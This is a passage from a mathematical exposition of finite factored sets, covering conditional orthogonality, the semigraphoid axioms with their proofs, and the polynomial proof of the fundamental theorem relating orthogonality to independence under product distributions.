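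### When one variable determines another

We can use conditional orthogonality to express that one variable is a function of another, by putting the same variable on both sides. Garrabrant's Proposition 25 states:

X ⊥ X | Y if and only if Y determines X.

X ⊥ X | Y means that h(X|y) is empty for every part y of Y, because the overlap of h(X|y) with itself is h(X|y). The history of a subpartition is empty exactly when the subpartition has at most one part, because the empty set generates those subpartitions and no others. So X ⊥ X | Y holds exactly when all the elements of each part of Y have the same value of X, which means that Y determines X.

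If Y is the indiscrete partition, this reduces to the earlier fact that a partition is orthogonal to itself only if it is indiscrete.

The proof also gives a third equivalent statement, that X is orthogonal to every partition given Y. If Y determines X, then h(X|y) is empty and can't overlap any other history. Conversely, if X is orthogonal to every partition given Y, then it is orthogonal to itself given Y. In the chain, for example, s₁ and s₂ determine the first relay's output, s₁ ⊕ s₂, so that output is orthogonal to every variable given (s₁, s₂).

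Independence works almost the same way. If X is independent of itself given Y under a distribution P, the product form of the definition gives

P(x ∩ y) · P(x ∩ y) = P(x ∩ y) · P(y)

for all x and y. So P(x ∩ y) is either 0 or P(y), which means that in every part y of positive probability, one value of X has all the probability. This is slightly weaker than saying that Y determines X. If the second bit is certain to copy the first, for example, it is independent of itself given the first. But the first bit does not determine the second as a partition of the two-bit set, because 00 and 01 have the same first bit.

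The gap disappears if we require independence under every product distribution. One of these distributions makes the parts of each factor equally likely, so every element has positive probability. Suppose X is independent of itself given Y under this distribution, and a part x of X overlaps a part y of Y. Then P(x ∩ y) is positive and must equal P(y). Since no element has probability zero, all of y lies inside x. Every part of Y therefore lies inside a part of X, so Y determines X. This proves the main theorem in the special case where the two variables are the same.

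Researchers who work with causal graphs usually state independences between disjoint sets of variables, so they have no reason to write X ⊥ X | Y, and they state deterministic relations separately. Garrabrant's definition of conditional orthogonality does not require disjointness, so a list of conditional orthogonalities can also record which variables are functions of which others.

He uses this when he infers time. In the slides of *Finite Factored Sets*, the data consist of two lists of triples (X, Y, Z): first those for which X ⊥ Y | Z holds, then those for which it does not. The earlier inference that the first bit comes strictly before the second relies on the bits being sometimes equal and sometimes not. He records this as a triple in the second list, with "Are the bits equal?" in the first two places and the indiscrete partition in the third. In another example, he uses a triple in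 the second list to record that the third bit of a string is not a function of the second bit.

### The thermometer again

The three-bit set gives a small model of the gas and thermometer from the first section. Let (s₁, s₂) stand for the energies of the particles, s₁ ⊕ s₂ for the temperature, and s₁ ⊕ s₂ ⊕ s₃ for the reading of a thermometer that is wrong when s₃ = 1.

| Variable | No condition | Given a temperature | Given the energies |
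|---|---|---|---|
| Energies | {B₁, B₂} | {B₁, B₂} | {} |
| Temperature | {B₁, B₂} | {} | {} |
| Reading | {B₁, B₂, B₃} | {B₃} | {B₃} |

The reading is orthogonal to the energies given the temperature, because their conditional histories, {B₃} and {B₁, B₂}, are disjoint. It is also orthogonal to the temperature given the energies, because the temperature then has an empty history. With no condition, the reading is entangled with both. No causal graph can show these three relations together, but a factored set with three factors of size 2 has all of them.

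The first orthogonality holds, as in the chain, because the energies affect the reading only through the temperature. The second is a case of Proposition 25 and would hold for any variable in place of the reading.

### The Game of Life

Garrabrant's slides also include a factored set, based on the Game of Life, that is too large to work out by listing its elements. The game consists of a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a fixed rule determines each cell's new state from its current state and those of its eight neighbors.

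S is the set of all computations that start from a square board with 2n + 1 rows and 2n + 1 columns. The factors are the initial states of the cells, so S has 2 to the power (2n + 1)² elements. Each later cell that we can compute from the initial board is a variable. The history of a cell at time t consists of the initial cells at most t rows and t columns away. Two cells, at times t and u, are orthogonal exactly when they are more than t + u rows or columns apart.

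In the same example, two cells at time 1 that are in the same row and two columns apart each have a history of nine initial cells. These histories overlap in the three cells of the column between them. If we condition on the states of those three cells, the other factors remain separate, and each history shrinks to at most six cells on its own side. The two cells are therefore orthogonal given the three initial cells that affect both, as in the common-cause example.

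Conditioning on a later cell has the opposite effect. A cell is alive at time 1 if exactly three of its neighbors were alive at time 0, or if exactly two were and the cell itself was alive. Given that it is alive at time 1, all nine initial cells form one block. The event treats the eight neighbors alike, so either they all share a block or each is in a different one. If they were in different blocks, we could combine a living neighbor from one starting position that leaves the cell alive with three other living neighbors from another, and the cell would be dead at time 1 because it had four living neighbors. The cell itself must also be in its neighbors' block. Otherwise we could take the cell from a position where it starts dead with three living neighbors, and the neighbors from a position where it starts alive with two, and the cell would stay dead.

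The states of a cell and its eight neighbors at time t determine the cell's state at time t + 1. By Proposition 25, the cell's state at time t + 1 is therefore orthogonal to every variable on the set, including itself, given those nine states.

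## The compositional semigraphoid axioms

Conditional orthogonality obeys five rules, which make up Garrabrant's Theorem 2. They let us derive new orthogonalities from known ones without computing any histories. Here X, Y, Z and W are any partitions of S, and we can read X ⊥ Y | Z as "once we know Z, Y is irrelevant to X".

- Symmetry: if X ⊥ Y | Z, then Y ⊥ X | Z. If Y is irrelevant to X, then X is irrelevant to Y.
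- Decomposition: if X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) | Z, then X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | Z. If two things are irrelevant together, each is irrelevant on its own.
- Weak union: if X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) | Z, then X ⊥ Y | (Z ∨ W). If two things are irrelevant together, learning one of them does not make the other relevant.
- Contraction: if X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | (Z ∨ Y), then X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) | Z. If Y is irrelevant, and W is irrelevant once we have learned Y, then the two are irrelevant together.
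- Composition: if X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | Z, then X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) | Z. If two things are each irrelevant on their own, they are irrelevant together.

A relation that satisfies symmetry, decomposition, weak union and contraction is a semigraphoid. If it also satisfies composition, it is a compositional semigraphoid. Conditional independence is a semigraphoid under every probability distribution, but it violates composition under some.

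### Origins, and two changes

*On the Intersection and Composition Properties of Conditional Independence* (Boege, 2025) traces the semigraphoid axioms to the statistician Philip Dawid, who published his account in 1979 and advocated conditional independence as a foundation for statistical inference. In 1985, Judea Pearl and Azaria Paz found that undirected graphs obey the same axioms if X ⊥ Y | Z means that every path from X to Y passes through Z. They coined "graphoid" for a semigraphoid that also satisfies the intersection axiom, which orthogonality does not.

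Boege combines decomposition, weak union and contraction into one equivalence:

X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) | Z if and only if X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | (Z ∨ Y)

We can therefore check Y and W one at a time, as long as we treat Y as known when we check W. Boege points out that the same pattern holds for linear independence of vectors and for several other notions of independence in mathematics.

In the usual axioms, the letters stand for disjoint sets of variables, and Y and W combine by union. Garrabrant replaces the sets of variables with partitions and the union with the common refinement, and he drops the disjointness condition.

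Decomposition covers more cases for partitions than for sets of variables. In the three-bit set, s₁ is orthogonal to s₂ and s₃ together. The version for sets of variables then gives s₁ ⊥ s₂ and s₁ ⊥ s₃, while the version for partitions also gives s₁ ⊥ (s₂ ⊕ s₃) and makes s₁ orthogonal to every other function of s₂ and s₃. In general, if T is coarser than Y, then Y ∨ T = Y, so X ⊥ Y | Z is the same as X ⊥ (Y ∨ T) | Z, and decomposition gives X ⊥ T | Z.

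Without the disjointness condition, we can also use a variable on both sides of the bar, and X ⊥ Y | Z always implies X ⊥ (Y ∨ Z) | Z. Since Z ∨ Y determines Z, Proposition 25 gives X ⊥ Z | (Z ∨ Y), and the implication then follows by contraction.

### Lemma 1: learning an orthogonal variable

The proofs of weak union and contraction need two lemmas about how histories change when we condition. In both lemmas, X and Y are partitions of an event E. We write h(X) for the history of X inside E and h(X|y) for its history inside a part y of Y.

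Lemma 1: if h(X) and h(Y) have no factor in common, then h(X|y) = h(X) for every part y of Y.

The lemma can fail when the histories overlap. For example, in the two-bit set with basis {X, Y}, the history of the first bit grows if we learn that the bits are equal.

To prove the lemma, let H = h(X). As in the earlier proof about splitting the factors into two groups, B∖H generates Y. For any s and r in E, this gives two facts about χ_H(s, r), the element that takes the factors in H from s and the others from r:

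- It lies in the same part of X as s, because H generates X.
- It lies in the same part of Y as r, because it equals χ_{B∖H}(r, s) and B∖H generates Y.

If s and t are both in y, then χ_H(s, t) is in y and has the same value of X as s. So H generates X|y, and h(X|y) is a subset of H.

It remains to show that H lies inside G, where G = h(X|y). To do this, we show that G generates X on all of E. Let s and t be any elements of E, and let r be an element of y.

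1. Let s′ = χ_H(s, r) and t′ = χ_H(t, r). Both are in y, and they have the same values of X as s and t.
2. Let u′ = χ_G(s′, t′). Since G generates X|y, u′ is in y and has the same value of X as s′, and so as s.
3. Let u = χ_H(u′, t). It is in E and has the same value of X as u′, and so as s.

On the factors in G, u agrees with u′, s′ and s. On the factors in H but not in G, it agrees with u′, t′ and t. Outside H, it agrees with t. Therefore u = χ_G(s, t), so G generates X and contains H.

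The converse of Lemma 1 is false. In the three-bit set, let X be whether the number of 1s is odd, and let Y be whether 1s are in the majority. Both have history {B₁, B₂, B₃}, so they are entangled. If 1s are in the minority, the string is 000, 001, 010 or 100. All three factors form one block for this event, and X still takes both values, so its history remains {B₁, B₂, B₃}. The same holds if 1s are in the majority.

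### Lemma 2: adding up histories in stages

Lemma 2: h(X ∨ Y) is the union of h(X) and the histories h(Y|x) for all parts x of X.

In the two-bit set, let X be the first bit, Y the second bit, and W whether both bits are 1. If the first bit is 0, W has only one value, so its history is empty. If the first bit is 1, W depends on the second bit, so its history is {Y}. The lemma gives h(X ∨ W) = {X} ∪ {} ∪ {Y} = {X, Y}.

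One direction of the proof is short. X is coarser than X ∨ Y, so h(X) lies inside h(X ∨ Y). Let G = h(X ∨ Y), and let s and t be in the same part x of X. Since G generates X ∨ Y, χ_G(s, t) is in the same parts of X and Y as s. This means that χ_G(s, t) stays in x and G generates Y|x, so G contains h(Y|x).

Conversely, let H = h(X), and let K be the union of H and all the histories h(Y|x). We need to show that K generates X ∨ Y. Garrabrant first proves this when X has two parts and then derives the general case, but his steps also work directly for any number of parts.

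Let s and t be in E, and let x be the part of X that contains s. For any part x′ of X, write C for h(Y|x′). We first show that χ_{H∪C}(s, v) is in x for every v in E. Pick an element r of x′. Both χ_H(r, s) and χ_H(r, v) are in x′, because H generates X. C satisfies the rectangle condition for x′, so the element that agrees with χ_H(r, s) on C and with χ_H(r, v) on all other factors is also in x′. Replacing its values on H with those of s gives an element of x, again because H generates X. This new element agrees with s on H ∪ C and with v on all other factors, so it is χ_{H∪C}(s, v).

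We start with v = χ_H(s, t), which is in x, and apply this step once for each part of X other than x. Each step gives v the values of s on another of the histories and keeps v in x. After these steps, only the factors in h(Y|x) may still need to change. Since s and v are both in x, taking those factors from s gives an element of x with the same value of Y as s. This element is χ_K(s, t), so K generates X ∨ Y.

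Lemma 2 and the union rule, h(X ∨ Y) = h(X) ∪ h(Y), together imply that every h(Y|x) lies inside h(X) ∪ h(Y). So when we learn the value of X, the history of Y can gain only factors that are in the history of X.

### Proof of the five axioms

Symmetry holds because the definition of conditional orthogonality treats X and Y alike.

Decomposition and composition follow from the union rule, without either lemma. For any part z of Z, the history of Y ∨ W given z is h(Y|z) ∪ h(W|z), which is disjoint from h(X|z) exactly when both h(Y|z) and h(W|z) are.

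For weak union, suppose X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) | Z, and let z ∩ w be any nonempty intersection of a part of Z with a part of W, that is, any part of Z ∨ W. By assumption, h(X|z) and h(W|z) are disjoint, so h(X|z ∩ w) = h(X|z) by Lemma 1. By Lemma 2, h(Y|z ∩ w) is contained in h(Y ∨ W|z), which is disjoint from h(X|z). So X and Y have disjoint histories given z ∩ w, and therefore X ⊥ Y | (Z ∨ W).

For contraction, suppose X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | (Z ∨ Y), and take any part z of Z. By Lemma 2, the history of Y ∨ W given z is the union of h(Y|z) and the histories h(W|z ∩ y) for the parts y of Y that overlap z. Because X ⊥ Y | Z, the histories h(X|z) and h(Y|z) are disjoint, so Lemma 1 gives h(X|z ∩ y) = h(X|z). Since X ⊥ W | (Z ∨ Y), this history is disjoint from h(W|z ∩ y). So h(X|z) is disjoint from the union.

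Garrabrant and colleagues prove composition from histories, but they give a shorter proof of the other axioms using the main theorem, which equates orthogonality with independence under every product distribution. Independence under any single distribution satisfies symmetry, decomposition, weak union and contraction, so orthogonality satisfies them too. This proof does not work for composition, because independence under a single distribution can violate it.

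### Composition and the uniform distribution

The earlier example of two fair coins violates composition. Any two of the variables X, Y and V are independent, but Y and V together determine X, so X is not independent of Y ∨ V.

No factorization of the set reproduces exactly these independences. Under {X, Y}, {X, V} or {Y, V}, only one of the three pairs is orthogonal, and under the trivial factorization none is. Garrabrant also allows models in which several elements of a larger factored set represent the same string, but these can't reproduce the independences either. X, Y and V are then partitions of the larger set, and each is still a function of the other two. If all three pairs were orthogonal, composition would give X ⊥ (Y ∨ V), and decomposition would give X ⊥ X, so X would have only one value.

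Garrabrant calls this "one major obstacle" to a project that began with logical induction, a method he and four co-authors published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to logical sentences. They hoped to use these probabilities to infer which sentences causally precede others. They considered Pearl's methods, which Garrabrant now thinks were bound to fail because so many of the variables determine one another. Factored sets allow for such variables, but he expects the uniform distribution on four elements to appear many times, at least approximately, in logical induction. For example, if two unproved sentences each have probability 1/2 and are independent, the claim that they have the same truth value also has probability 1/2 and is independent of each of them. Garrabrant does not know how to infer an order in such cases.

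Causal graphs have the same limitation, because d-separation also has the composition property. Composition matters for programs that search for the variables relevant to X by adding one at a time. With the fair coins, such a program would find Y and V each irrelevant and stop without discovering that together they determine X. Boege mentions one such algorithm, IAMB, whose proof of correctness requires composition.

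The uniform distribution also gives an example of variables that are pairwise but not jointly independent. Mayer, who also proves the axioms, points out that this cannot happen with orthogonality. If several variables are pairwise orthogonal, applying composition repeatedly shows that each is orthogonal to all the others together.

### When composition holds in probability

Composition can fail even when the outcomes are not equally likely and no variable is determined by the others. Boege gives a family of distributions on three bits in which it fails although every string has positive probability. In one of them, the four strings that start with 0 each have probability 1/8, 100 and 111 each have probability 1/16, and 101 and 110 each have probability 3/16. The first bit is 1 with probability 1/2, and learning the second bit or the third alone does not change this. But if we learn that both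 are 0, the probability falls to (1/16)/(3/16) = 1/3.

So requiring enough outcomes to be possible does not guarantee composition. Composition does hold for jointly normal variables. Boege also gives a criterion in terms of mutual information, a measure of dependence that is never negative and is zero exactly when two variables are independent. Composition holds for X, Y and W if learning Y does not increase the mutual information between X and W. Suppose X is independent of Y and of W separately. The mutual information between X and W is then 0, and it is still 0 once we know Y. So X is independent of W given Y, and by contraction X is independent of Y and W together. With the fair coins, learning the second bit raises the mutual information between X and V from 0 to 1 bit.

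A conversation meets this criterion. Suppose Alice and Bob start with private random data, which may be correlated, and take turns sending messages. Each computes their messages from their own data and the earlier messages. To somebody who has read the messages, Alice's data and Bob's data are no more correlated than before. Composition therefore holds for Alice's data, Bob's data and the messages.

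### Intersection

Intersection is the axiom that turns a semigraphoid into a graphoid:

If X ⊥ Y | (Z ∨ W) and X ⊥ W | (Z ∨ Y), then X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) | Z.

Intersection fails for orthogonality in every factored set with at least two elements. Under this axiom, if Y is irrelevant to X once we know W, and W is irrelevant to X once we know Y, then both are irrelevant to X. For a counterexample, let X, Y and W all be the same nontrivial partition U, and let Z be the indiscrete partition. Both assumptions become U ⊥ U | U, which holds by Proposition 25 because U determines itself. The conclusion becomes U ⊥ U, which is false because it holds only if U is indiscrete.

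It can also fail for three different variables. In the thermometer example, the reading is orthogonal to the energies given the temperature and to the temperature given the energies, but it is entangled with both. The energies determine the temperature there, but the failure doesn't require one variable to determine another. Suppose two neighbors both know whether it rained last night, and each also knows a private fact. A forecaster's record of whether it rained may be wrong. With four bits as factors, let s₁ be whether it rained, s₂ and s₃ the private facts, and s₄ whether the record is wrong. The record is then s₁ ⊕ s₄, and the neighbors know (s₁, s₂) and (s₁, s₃). Given what one neighbor knows, the record has history {B₄} and the other neighbor's knowledge depends only on their private fact, so the two are orthogonal. Without conditioning, the record's history is {B₁, B₄}, which shares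 B₁ with the history of each neighbor's knowledge.

Probability theory has the same counterexamples, but Boege surveys conditions that rule them out. The best known condition is that every combination of values of the variables has positive probability. It isn't enough for every element of S to have positive probability. For example, if Y and W are both copies of the first bit, no element of S has Y = 0 and W = 1, so that combination has probability zero.

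Peter Gács and János Körner's work on common information leads to a weaker condition, which uses a graph with a node for each value of Y and each value of W. Two nodes are connected by an edge if their values can occur together. If the graph is in one piece, intersection holds for Y and W with any X, when Z is indiscrete. If it is in several pieces, the variable that records the piece is a function of Y and also a function of W, so taking it as X gives a counterexample. In the example of the neighbors, the graph has two pieces, one for rain and one for no rain.

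Boege also shows that, given the semigraphoid axioms, composition and intersection are converses of each other. If we leave out Z, composition is the implication from X ⊥ Y and X ⊥ W to X ⊥ Y | W and X ⊥ W | Y, and intersection is the reverse implication. Orthogonality satisfies composition but not intersection.

### Whether the axioms are complete

The five axioms are necessary conditions, so no factored set produces a list of orthogonalities and entanglements that violates any of them. A complete set of axioms would also let us derive every orthogonality that follows from others in all factored sets.

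Hannula (2023), in *Conditional independence on semiring relations*, recounts what happened to this question in probability. Pearl conjectured that the semigraphoid axioms were complete. The mathematician Milan Studený then found another rule, which holds under every distribution but does not follow from them. It equates two lists of statements:

- X ⊥ Y, X ⊥ Y | (Z ∨ W), Z ⊥ W | X and Z ⊥ W | Y
- Z ⊥ W, Z ⊥ W | (X ∨ Y), X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ Y | W

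If all four statements in one list hold, so do all four in the other. Each statement means that a certain mutual information is zero. If we write these quantities in terms of entropies, which measure uncertainty, and add up each list, most terms cancel and the two totals are equal. Since mutual information is never negative, if the four quantities for one list are all zero, so are the four for the other.

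By the main theorem, the rule also holds for orthogonality, because it holds under each product distribution separately. But the five axioms do not imply it. Suppose the four statements in the first list, with their mirror images, are the only nontrivial ones that hold among four variables. Weak union and decomposition apply only to statements with two variables combined on one side, and there are none. Composition applies only to two statements that share a variable and have the same condition, such as X ⊥ Y and X ⊥ W, and there are no such pairs. Contraction applies only to pairs such as X ⊥ Y and X ⊥ W | Y, but X and W never appear on opposite sides. All five axioms therefore hold, while the rule fails because Z ⊥ W is missing. No factored set produces this pattern, so the five axioms are not complete for orthogonality.

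Studený later proved that no finite list of axioms is complete for probabilistic conditional independence. This does not settle whether a finite complete list exists for orthogonality, because orthogonality obeys composition and probabilistic independence does not in general. Garrabrant proves that the five axioms hold but does not address completeness. Mayer proves that a list of desired properties uniquely determines the definition of history, but this does not give a complete list of rules for deriving one orthogonality from others.

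For probability, even an infinite list of axioms would not give a general procedure for deciding whether one conditional independence follows from others, because Cheuk Ting Li has proved that no algorithm can do this in every case. According to *On the Complexity of the Conditional Independence Implication Problem With Bounded Cardinalities* (2024), the problem becomes decidable if we limit how many values each variable can take, since we can then write it as an arithmetic formula about the probabilities of the outcomes.

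## The fundamental theorem and its proof

The definition of conditional orthogonality uses only the factors and no probabilities. The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets, Theorem 3 in Garrabrant's paper, connects it to probability:

X ⊥ Y | Z if and only if X and Y are independent given Z under every product distribution on F.

Here F = (S, B) is a finite factored set, and X, Y and Z can be any partitions of S. Garrabrant and colleagues call the two directions soundness and completeness. Soundness means that if X and Y are orthogonal given Z, they are independent given Z, whatever probabilities we assign to the parts of the factors. Completeness means that if X and Y are not orthogonal given Z, they are dependent given Z for at least one such assignment.

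The simplest definition of a history inside an event is unsound, since it makes two bits orthogonal given that at least one of them is 1. The rectangle condition fixes this by making some histories larger. Larger histories overlap more often, which could have made variables non-orthogonal even when they are independent under every product distribution, but completeness guarantees that this never happens.

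Garrabrant's proof assigns a polynomial to every event. A question about infinitely many distributions then becomes a question about how a few polynomials factor.

### Product distributions

For s in S and a factor b, [s]_b denotes the part of b that contains s. A probability distribution P on S is a product distribution on F if, for every s in S, P(s) is the product of P([s]_b) over all factors b.

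To construct a product distribution, we give the parts of each factor nonnegative weights that add up to 1. We then set the probability of each element to the product of the weights of the parts containing it. The elements correspond exactly to the ways of choosing one part from each factor, so their probabilities add up to the product of the factors' totals, which is 1. The same calculation with one part held fixed shows that the probability of that part is its weight. Every product distribution arises in this way.

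The factors are then jointly independent, not merely independent in pairs as X, Y and V are for two fair coins.

Some weights can be zero, so the theorem uses the product form of conditional independence, P(x ∩ z) · P(y ∩ z) = P(x ∩ y ∩ z) · P(z).

Under the trivial factorization {D}, every distribution on S is a product distribution, and the history of a variable given z is empty if the variable has only one value on z and {D} otherwise. The theorem then reduces to the purely probabilistic statement that X and Y are independent given Z under every distribution on S exactly when, in each part of Z, at least one of them has only one value. We can confirm completeness here without polynomials. Suppose both variables take several values on z. Then some two elements of z differ in both X and Y. To find them, we start with two elements that differ in X. If these have the same value of Y, then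 z contains a third element with another value of Y, and it differs in X from at least one of the two. If we give each element of the resulting pair probability 1/2, each variable determines the other, so X and Y are dependent given z.

### The characteristic polynomial of an event

We now treat the parts of the factors as algebraic variables, so that we can add and multiply them. The characteristic polynomial Q_E of an event E has one term for each element of E. The term for an element s, called the monomial of s, is the product of its parts [s]_b over all factors b.

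In the two-bit set with basis {X, Y}, the variables are x₀, x₁, y₀ and y₁, and the monomial of 01 is x₀y₁. The table gives the polynomials of three events and their values for two fair bits and for independent bits that are 0 with probability 3/4 and 2/3.

| Event E | Q_E | Fair bits | Biased bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | x₀y₀ + x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ + x₁y₁ | 1 | 1 |
| {00, 11} | x₀y₀ + x₁y₁ | 1/2 | 7/12 |
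| {01, 10, 11} | x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ + x₁y₁ | 3/4 | 1/2 |

To evaluate Q_E at a distribution P, written Q_E(P), we replace each part by its probability. If P is a product distribution, the monomial of s becomes P(s), so the sum over the elements of E is P(E):

P(E) = Q_E(P)

Conversely, if this equation holds for every event, then it holds for every one-element event, so P is a product distribution. The value 7/12 in the table is the probability of a bleen symbol from the earlier example.

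Q_S always evaluates to 1, because x₀ + x₁ and y₀ + y₁ do, but it is not the constant polynomial 1. The proof depends on keeping these sums rather than replacing them with 1, because they carry information about which factors are free to vary within an event.

Different elements lie in different parts of at least one factor, and no part belongs to two factors, so different elements have different monomials. The polynomial Q_E therefore determines the event E. Every term of Q_E has coefficient 1 and contains exactly one part of each factor, so no variable appears squared.

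The polynomial of an event depends on the basis. Under {X, V}, the string 00 has the monomial x₀v₀ and 11 has x₁v₀, so the polynomial of {00, 11} is (x₀ + x₁)v₀. Under {X, Y}, the polynomial of this event does not factor this way.

### How the polynomials factor

For a set C of factors, let poly_C(E) be the sum of the distinct monomials we get from the elements of E by keeping only their parts in C. It has one term for each combination of values that the factors in C take on E. For E = {00, 01}, the polynomial for {X} is x₀, because both strings have the same first bit, and the polynomial for {Y} is y₀ + y₁. If C is the whole basis, poly_C(E) is Q_E.

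These polynomials multiply in the same way that the chimera function combines elements. If C and C′ are sets of factors with no factor in common, and T and R are events, then

poly_C(T) · poly_C′(R) = poly_(C∪C′)(χ_C(T, R))

Each term in the expanded left side combines the C-parts of some t in T with the C′-parts of some r in R, which gives the monomial of χ_C(t, r) on C ∪ C′. The two polynomials have no variables in common, so different pairs of monomials give different products, and each monomial on the right side appears exactly once on the left.

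Suppose the rectangle condition holds for C, so that χ_C(E, E) = E. Taking E for both events and letting C′ be the remaining factors, we get

Q_E = poly_C(E) · poly_C′(E)

So every set that satisfies the rectangle condition gives a way to factor Q_E. These are the only ways, apart from moving a constant factor from one polynomial to the other. Suppose E is nonempty and Q_E = p · q.

1. No variable occurs in both p and q, since it would then appear squared or to a higher power in Q_E.
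2. Each term of p therefore multiplies with each term of q to give a separate term of Q_E, with nothing to collect or cancel.
3. The parts of a single factor b cannot occur in both p and q. If they did, some term of Q_E would contain two parts of b. Since b occurs in every term of Q_E, its parts are all in p or all in q.
4. Let C be the set of factors whose parts are in p. The terms of p are then the monomials in poly_C(E). Their coefficients are all equal to some number r, and those of q are all 1/r, because each product of two coefficients is 1.

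So p = r · poly_C(E) and q = (1/r) · poly_C′(E), where C′ contains the remaining factors. By the multiplication rule, p · q is the polynomial of χ_C(E, E). Since p · q is also Q_E, χ_C(E, E) = E, and C satisfies the rectangle condition.

A nonconstant polynomial is irreducible if it is not a product of two nonconstant polynomials. The sets that satisfy the rectangle condition are the unions of blocks, so Q_E is the product of the polynomials poly_A(E) over all the blocks A of E. Each poly_A(E) is irreducible. If it were a product of two nonconstant polynomials, each would divide Q_E, so each would come from a nonempty set of factors that satisfies the rectangle condition. The two sets would be disjoint subsets of A, so each would be a nonempty proper subset of a block and could not be a union of blocks.

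| Event in the two-bit set | Q_E, factored | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| S | (x₀ + x₁)(y₀ + y₁) | {X} and {Y} |
| {00, 01} | x₀(y₀ + y₁) | {X} and {Y} |
| {11} | x₁ · y₁ | {X} and {Y} |
| {00, 11} | x₀y₀ + x₁y₁ | {X, Y} |
| {01, 10, 11} | x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ + x₁y₁ | {X, Y} |

The last polynomial is irreducible. Any factorization would have the form (αx₀ + βx₁)(γy₀ + δy₁). There is no x₀y₀ term, so α or γ would have to be 0, but the terms x₀y₁ and x₁y₀ require αδ = 1 and βγ = 1.

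In the three-bit set, write a₀ and a₁ for the parts of B₁, c₀ and c₁ for those of B₂, and d₀ and d₁ for those of B₃. Let E be the event that the first two bits are equal, which consists of 000, 001, 110 and 111. Then

Q_E = a₀c₀d₀ + a₀c₀d₁ + a₁c₁d₀ + a₁c₁d₁ = (a₀c₀ + a₁c₁)(d₀ + d₁)

The blocks of this event are {B₁, B₂} and {B₃}, and each has its own polynomial. If we set every variable to 1, the equation becomes 4 = 2 · 2, which is the count we used earlier to find the blocks. The event that the number of 1s is even has only one block, so its polynomial, a₀c₀d₀ + a₀c₁d₁ + a₁c₀d₁ + a₁c₁d₀, does not factor.

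### Lemma 3

Garrabrant's Lemma 3 translates conditional orthogonality into algebra. For partitions X, Y and Z, the following are equivalent:

- Orthogonality: X ⊥ Y | Z.
- Divisibility: Q_z divides Q_(x∩z) · Q_(y∩z) for all parts x, y and z.
- Identity: Q_z · Q_(x∩y∩z) = Q_(x∩z) · Q_(y∩z) for all parts x, y and z.

The identity has the same form as the equation for conditional independence, with polynomials in place of probabilities. It clearly implies divisibility, so the proof only needs to show that orthogonality implies the identity and that divisibility implies orthogonality.

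**From orthogonality to the identity.** Fix a part z of Z, and let C be h(X|z) and C′ the set of all other factors. As we saw when splitting the factors into two groups, C generates X|z and C′ generates Y|z. For any x and y, this gives four equations between events:

- χ_C(z, z) = z, by the rectangle condition.
- χ_C(x ∩ z, z) = x ∩ z, because C generates X|z.
- χ_C(z, y ∩ z) = y ∩ z, because C′ generates Y|z.
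- χ_C(x ∩ z, y ∩ z) = x ∩ y ∩ z. The left side lies inside x ∩ z and inside y ∩ z by the two previous equations, and it contains x ∩ y ∩ z because χ_C(s, s) = s.

The multiplication rule turns each of them into a factorization:

| Polynomial | Part from C | Part from C′ |
|---|---|---|
| Q_z | poly_C(z) | poly_C′(z) |
| Q_(x∩z) | poly_C(x ∩ z) | poly_C′(z) |
| Q_(y∩z) | poly_C(z) | poly_C′(y ∩ z) |
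| Q_(x∩y∩z) | poly_C(x ∩ z) | poly_C′(y ∩ z) |

Q_z · Q_(x∩y∩z) and Q_(x∩z) · Q_(y∩z) are products of the same four polynomials, so they are equal. If one of the events is empty, its polynomial is 0 and the argument still works.

The chain from the section on conditional orthogonality shows how this works in practice. Let X be the bit that the sender sends, Y the bit that arrives, and z the event that the first relay passes on a 0, which means that the first two bits are equal. Inside z, the bit that arrives equals the third bit. For a sent 0 and a received 0, the polynomials are:

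- Q_z = (a₀c₀ + a₁c₁)(d₀ + d₁)
- Q_(x∩z) = a₀c₀(d₀ + d₁)
- Q_(y∩z) = (a₀c₀ + a₁c₁)d₀
- Q_(x∩y∩z) = a₀c₀d₀

The product of the first and last probabilities equals the product of the middle two. If the sender is equally likely to send 0 or 1 and each relay flips the bit with probability 1/10, the four probabilities are 0.5, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.405, and both products are 0.2025.

**From divisibility to orthogonality.** Suppose Q_z divides Q_(x∩z) · Q_(y∩z) for all x, y and z, but X and Y are not orthogonal given Z. Then for some z, the histories h(X|z) and h(Y|z) share a factor b. Let A be the block of z that contains b, and let p = poly_A(z). Since p is an irreducible factor of Q_z, it divides Q_(x∩z) · Q_(y∩z) for all x and y.

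This step uses unique factorization. Polynomials with real coefficients factor into irreducible polynomials in only one way, up to constants and order, just as whole numbers factor into primes. So an irreducible polynomial that divides a product of two polynomials must divide at least one of them. Therefore p divides Q_(x∩z) for every x, or p divides Q_(y∩z) for every y. Otherwise we could pick an x and a y for which p divides neither polynomial, although it divides their product.

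The argument would not work with Q_z in place of p. In the two-bit set, let Z be the indiscrete partition. Then Q_(x₀) · Q_(y₀) is x₀(y₀ + y₁) · (x₀ + x₁)y₀. The polynomial Q_S = (x₀ + x₁)(y₀ + y₁) divides this product but neither Q_(x₀) nor Q_(y₀), just as 6 divides 4 · 9 but neither 4 nor 9. Its irreducible factor y₀ + y₁ divides Q_(x₀), and the other, x₀ + x₁, divides Q_(y₀). When X and Y are orthogonal, the irreducible factors of Q_z can always be split between the two sides in this way. A block in both histories would prevent this, because it would have to go to both sides.

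Suppose p divides Q_(x∩z) for every x. (If it divides Q_(y∩z) for every y, we exchange X and Y.) Take any x that overlaps z. We know that every divisor of Q_(x∩z) is a constant times poly_G(x ∩ z) for some set G that satisfies the rectangle condition for x ∩ z. The variables in p are parts of the factors in A, so G = A, and the constant is 1 because all the coefficients are 1. This gives

poly_A(z) = poly_A(x ∩ z)

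The factors in A therefore take the same combinations of values on x ∩ z as on all of z. If A′ is the set of factors outside A, then

Q_(x∩z) = poly_A(x ∩ z) · poly_A′(x ∩ z) = poly_A(z) · poly_A′(x ∩ z)

By the multiplication rule, the last expression is the polynomial of χ_A(z, x ∩ z). Since a polynomial determines its event, x ∩ z = χ_A(z, x ∩ z) = χ_A′(x ∩ z, z). This holds for every x that overlaps z, so A′ generates X|z and therefore contains the history h(X|z). But b is in this history and not in A′, which is a contradiction.

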